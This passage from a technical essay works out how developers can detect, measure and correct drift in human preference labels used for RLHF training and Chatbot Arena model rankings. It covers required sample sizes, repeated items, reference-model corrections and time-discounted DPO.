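3. Compare b² with the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the effective number of labels on pairs that differ in the feature.
4. Convert b to log-odds and calculate how much training would change the feature's frequency.

If b² is much smaller than the sampling variance, the developer should buy more labels before worrying about drift. If b² is larger, the developer can still ignore drift when the change in step 4 is too small to matter.

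### Setting a tolerance before measuring

Step 4 also determines how small a shift the developer has to look for. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers open with praise, and the developer would accept 25 percent. This lets the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.33, a factor of 1.33. Training multiplies the odds by exp(d/λ), so the largest acceptable shift d is λ log 1.33, or about 0.29λ. Near an even choice, a change of one percentage point shifts the log-odds by 0.04.

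To look for such a shift, the developer can compare n labels from one period with n from another. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. For it to detect a real shift δ four times in five (80 percent power), δ has to be 2.8 standard errors. Near an even choice, this gives

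n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.25 / δ² = 3.92/δ².

| λ | Largest acceptable shift | Labels needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | about 770 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 points | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 points | about 76,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 points | about 300,000 |

Detecting a two-point shift takes about 9,800 labels in each period. The two periods together need about 19,600 labels, which is 30 percent of a dataset as large as OpenAI's release of 64,832 summary comparisons. If the developer missed the shift and trained at λ = 0.1, the share of answers containing praise would rise from 20 to 36 percent.

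### Why the real number is usually higher

The formula's sample size includes only labels on pairs that differ in the feature. If one pair in a thousand differs in whether the answer advises seeing a doctor, getting 9,800 useful labels requires collecting 9.8 million in each period. Pairs on which most raters agree also carry less information, so detecting the same shift in log-odds takes about 27,000 labels when 90 percent of raters prefer one answer.

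Testing 20 features for drift at the 5 percent level will produce one false alarm on average, even if nothing has drifted. Dividing the level by 20 prevents most false alarms, but detecting a two-point shift then requires about 18,700 labels per period instead of 9,800.

Labels from the same week may also share a disturbance, such as a news event. If these disturbances typically move the share by one point, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many labels each week contains. Detecting a two-point shift would then take at least four weeks of labels from each period. Shared weekly events mattered in the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed.

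Failing to find drift in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none. To rule out a two-point shift, a developer needs a 95 percent confidence interval that lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. Even if preferences haven't changed at all, an 80 percent chance of getting such an interval requires about 13,100 labels per period, more than are needed to detect a two-point shift.

A small sample can also make drift look too large in step 3, because squaring an estimate makes random errors in either direction positive. With 1,000 labels per period and no drift, the average squared estimate would correspond to a shift of 2.2 points. Subtracting the estimate's variance from its square removes this excess on average.

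### Repeating the same comparisons

Having the same raters judge the same pairs again keeps lasting differences between raters and between pairs from affecting the comparison. If a share c of the choices change and the net shift is small, the standard error of that shift is about √(c/n), where n is the number of repeated judgments. Detecting a net shift of δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level then takes about 7.84c/δ² repeats.

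In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32 percent of choices did not repeat. If the same share changed in a study of drift, detecting a two-point net shift would take about 6,300 repeats. That is about a third fewer than the 9,800 labels, but each repeat also needs a first judgment to compare it with. If every rater chose at random, half of the choices would change and repeats would no longer reduce the number of labels needed.

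The three-day test had 75 repeats. A test of that size could reliably detect only net shifts of about 18 points or more, and it would miss a ten-point shift about two-thirds of the time.

People were somewhat more consistent in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 percent of the time. If the departures were independent, two answers from the same person would differ 11 to 32 percent of the time, so 2,200 to 6,300 repeats would be enough. Answers were less stable in cases with more trade-offs. Close calls are also where a small shift in preferences changes the most choices.

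That study's design is worth copying. Each session showed six cases twice, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled to make the cases harder to remember. Differences between the two answers within a session measure ordinary inconsistency, which a developer can compare with the changes between sessions. If 15 percent of choices change within an hour and 20 percent change over a month, individual preferences have probably moved. These changes count as drift only if more people moved in one direction than the other.

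The number of raters also limits how small a shift the test can detect. If individual raters' preferences typically shift by ten points in one direction or another, the average shift across 40 raters has a standard error of 1.6 points. The test then can't reliably detect a common shift below about 4.4 points, however many pairs each rater judges again.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including small sets of repeated items as a cheap check on data quality. Such a set can expose careless raters or a large shift, but it can't rule out a shift of one or two points. They also note that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates that such tests need. By contrast, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes dates as often available but rater identities as less reliable. A developer who has neither would have to start collecting them in the next labelling campaign.

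Even a well-measured change may have a cause other than the raters' preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes controlling for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes. If the trend disappears with these controls, the case for drift is weaker.

### Correcting with reference items that do not change

A developer can also keep some unchanged items in the labelling stream to measure how the raters' standard changes. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena with 18 unchanged models, each of which had received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much "both are bad" votes had risen or fallen each month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those monthly effects from the votes on the model's own pairs.

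The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Each model's correction was calculated without its own votes, so this is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all the models. Three models still rose significantly and one fell significantly. With 18 models, about one significant result would be expected by chance, so some of these four trends probably reflect something specific to the model.

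The method can't correct drift in how raters judge a single feature, such as length, because it subtracts the same amount from every model in a given month. Suppose raters lose patience with long answers, so that rejections rise by three points for wordy models and fall by three points for terse ones. If the reference models are half wordy and half terse, the estimated month effect is zero and the correction changes nothing. If they are all wordy, the correction subtracts three points from every model's rejection rate, so the wordy models look unchanged and the terse ones appear to have improved by six points.

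To correct for a taste such as brevity, the developer needs reference pairs that differ mainly in length, and a separate set of pairs for each other feature of interest. Both the prompts and the answers should be saved and reused. Chen and colleagues point out that their unchanged models still received new prompts, so fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. They also suggest asking annotators for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability in every comparison, which would directly record both their ranking and their standard.

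Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and raw figures, because people may really need more from an assistant than they used to.

### Giving old labels less weight

A developer who suspects drift but can't measure it well can reduce the influence of older labels. In the method of Son and colleagues, called non-stationary direct preference optimization, the Bradley-Terry model includes the date of the choice:

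P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

The developer wants the scores at the present time T, but has labels only from earlier times. The method fits the present scores to all of the labels and multiplies each label's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T)).

With γ = 0.9, the newest batch has weight 1, the one before it has weight 0.9, and the batch ten steps before the newest has weight 0.35. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. To train the language model without a separate reward model, Son and colleagues replace each score with λ log(π/π₀), as in ordinary direct preference optimization. They note that a developer could target preferences at an earlier date by discounting labels from before and after it.

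Discounting lowers bias and raises variance. For a long series of equal batches, the effective number of batches is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a developer with 100 batches keeps about 19 batches' worth of data, but the labels are on average 9 batches old instead of about 50.

The table applies this to 100 batches of 500 labels, where support for an answer rises by 0.02 percentage points per batch, or about two points in all. The target is support in the final batch. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, combining bias and random error.

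| γ | Effective batches | Bias | Error if every pair differs in the feature | Error if 1 pair in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

Discounting with γ = 0.9 roughly halves the error for the common feature and doubles it for the rare one. The method uses a single γ for the whole dataset, so the developer can't choose the best value for each feature.

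The theory behind the method also requires a number that the developer is unlikely to have. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues recommend γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features, T is the number of time steps and B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences. Over 100 steps, γ would be 0.95 if B is a quarter of d, and 0.9 if B equals d. The analysis assumes that B is known, but the developer may be discounting because the drift was too hard to measure.

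### What the simulations tested

In the simplest simulation by Son and colleagues, preferences were constant for 33 steps, shifted towards a different set of features over the next 33, and then stayed constant. With 20 labels per step, discounting kept accuracy above 80 percent for γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Using only the most recent 33 steps worked about as well in the end, but this window happened to contain exactly the labels collected after the change. Longer windows did worse because they included outdated preferences.

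They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on survey answers that moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting gave accuracies above 60 percent, compared with around 55 percent for ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped. They had kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, so opinions shifted much more than the one or two points that seem plausible for working raters.

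The advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the preferences switched late to those of a different reward model and most of the labels reversed. In another set of experiments with a sudden switch, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which they knew because they had chosen it. A developer with real labels would have to guess the date.

With no drift, discounting was as accurate as ordinary training. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is harmless when drift is absent or trivial. The table suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because discarding most of the information about a rare feature can distort the reward learned for it while barely affecting overall accuracy.

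Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence about real choices, though they did not test discounting. They trained a separate model for each participant, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The least stable group's models also mostly became less accurate as the models aged, which suggests that recent choices were more informative. But some of these participants may just have been inconsistent, and discounting their old choices would then discard data without removing any bias. Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting when preferences have legitimately changed and noise-tolerant methods when the instability is random, but their data often do not show which a participant needs.

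A developer can test discounting on real labels by holding out the latest batch and training on the earlier ones with several values of the discount factor γ. The comparison should use average loss on the held-out labels, because correcting for a shift doesn't improve accuracy if the majority preference stays the same. Correcting for a shift from 50 to 52 percent improves the loss by only 0.0008 per label, and detecting that reliably takes about 19,600 held-out labels. A test with fewer labels can support discounting when drift is large, but it can't show that small drift is harmless.

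### Verdict for a ranking of models

Suppose a developer wants to rank models by the public's preferences in August 2024, using Chatbot Arena votes from January to August of that year. Chen and colleagues analyzed 587,377 votes from these months that favored one answer over the other. Their 95 percent interval for the change in how often the stronger model won extends at most 1.9 percentage points in either direction. If any change was steady and the votes were spread evenly over the period, the stronger model's win rate across all eight months differs from its August rate by at most about one point.

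Step 3 alone doesn't show whether the developer can ignore the drift. If the votes were independent, the random error would be about 0.06 points, much smaller than a one-point bias. But the developer is only ranking the models, and no training enlarges the bias. The closest models in this analysis are 20 rating points apart, which corresponds to an expected score of about 53 to 47 with ties counted as half a win. A one-point error would not reverse that order, so the developer can ignore drift of this average size.

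This conclusion applies only to the ranking as a whole, since individual pairs may have shifted more than the average. It doesn't apply to training a reward model on the same votes, because at λ = 0.1 an undetected one-point shift towards a feature would raise the share of answers with that feature from 20 to 27 percent.

### Verdict for pooled absolute verdicts

Now suppose the developer uses the "both are bad" votes from the same months to train a filter, counting each one as a rejection of both answers. The filter is meant to predict what share of people would reject an answer in August. On unchanged pairs of models, the share of these votes rose by about 14 points in 7.4 months. If the votes were evenly spread over that period and the rise was steady, the pooled labels understate the August rejection rate by about seven points. The random error in the average of 1,155,923 votes is about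 0.04 points if the votes are independent, and only about 0.09 points after allowing for events that affect many votes in the same week.

When the filter predicts that 18 percent of people will reject an answer, about 25 percent would reject it in August. If the developer discards answers with predicted rejection rates above 20 percent, the filter will wrongly keep this one.

Using the votes as a reward can cause a different problem. Suppose a harmless habit, such as ending with a question, appears only in models that joined halfway through the period. Voters rejected answers about seven percentage points more often in the second half, so a reward model trained without dates could penalise the habit by about 0.5 in log-odds. Training at λ = 0.5 would cut the habit from 20 to about 8 percent of answers, and λ = 0.1 would nearly eliminate it.

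The developer can't ignore drift in this dataset, but could remove most of it by using month effects estimated from unchanged models. The remaining drift would be 0.19 points a month, so the 14-point rise would shrink to about 1.4 points. The developer could then set the corrected labels to the August standard and keep all the votes.
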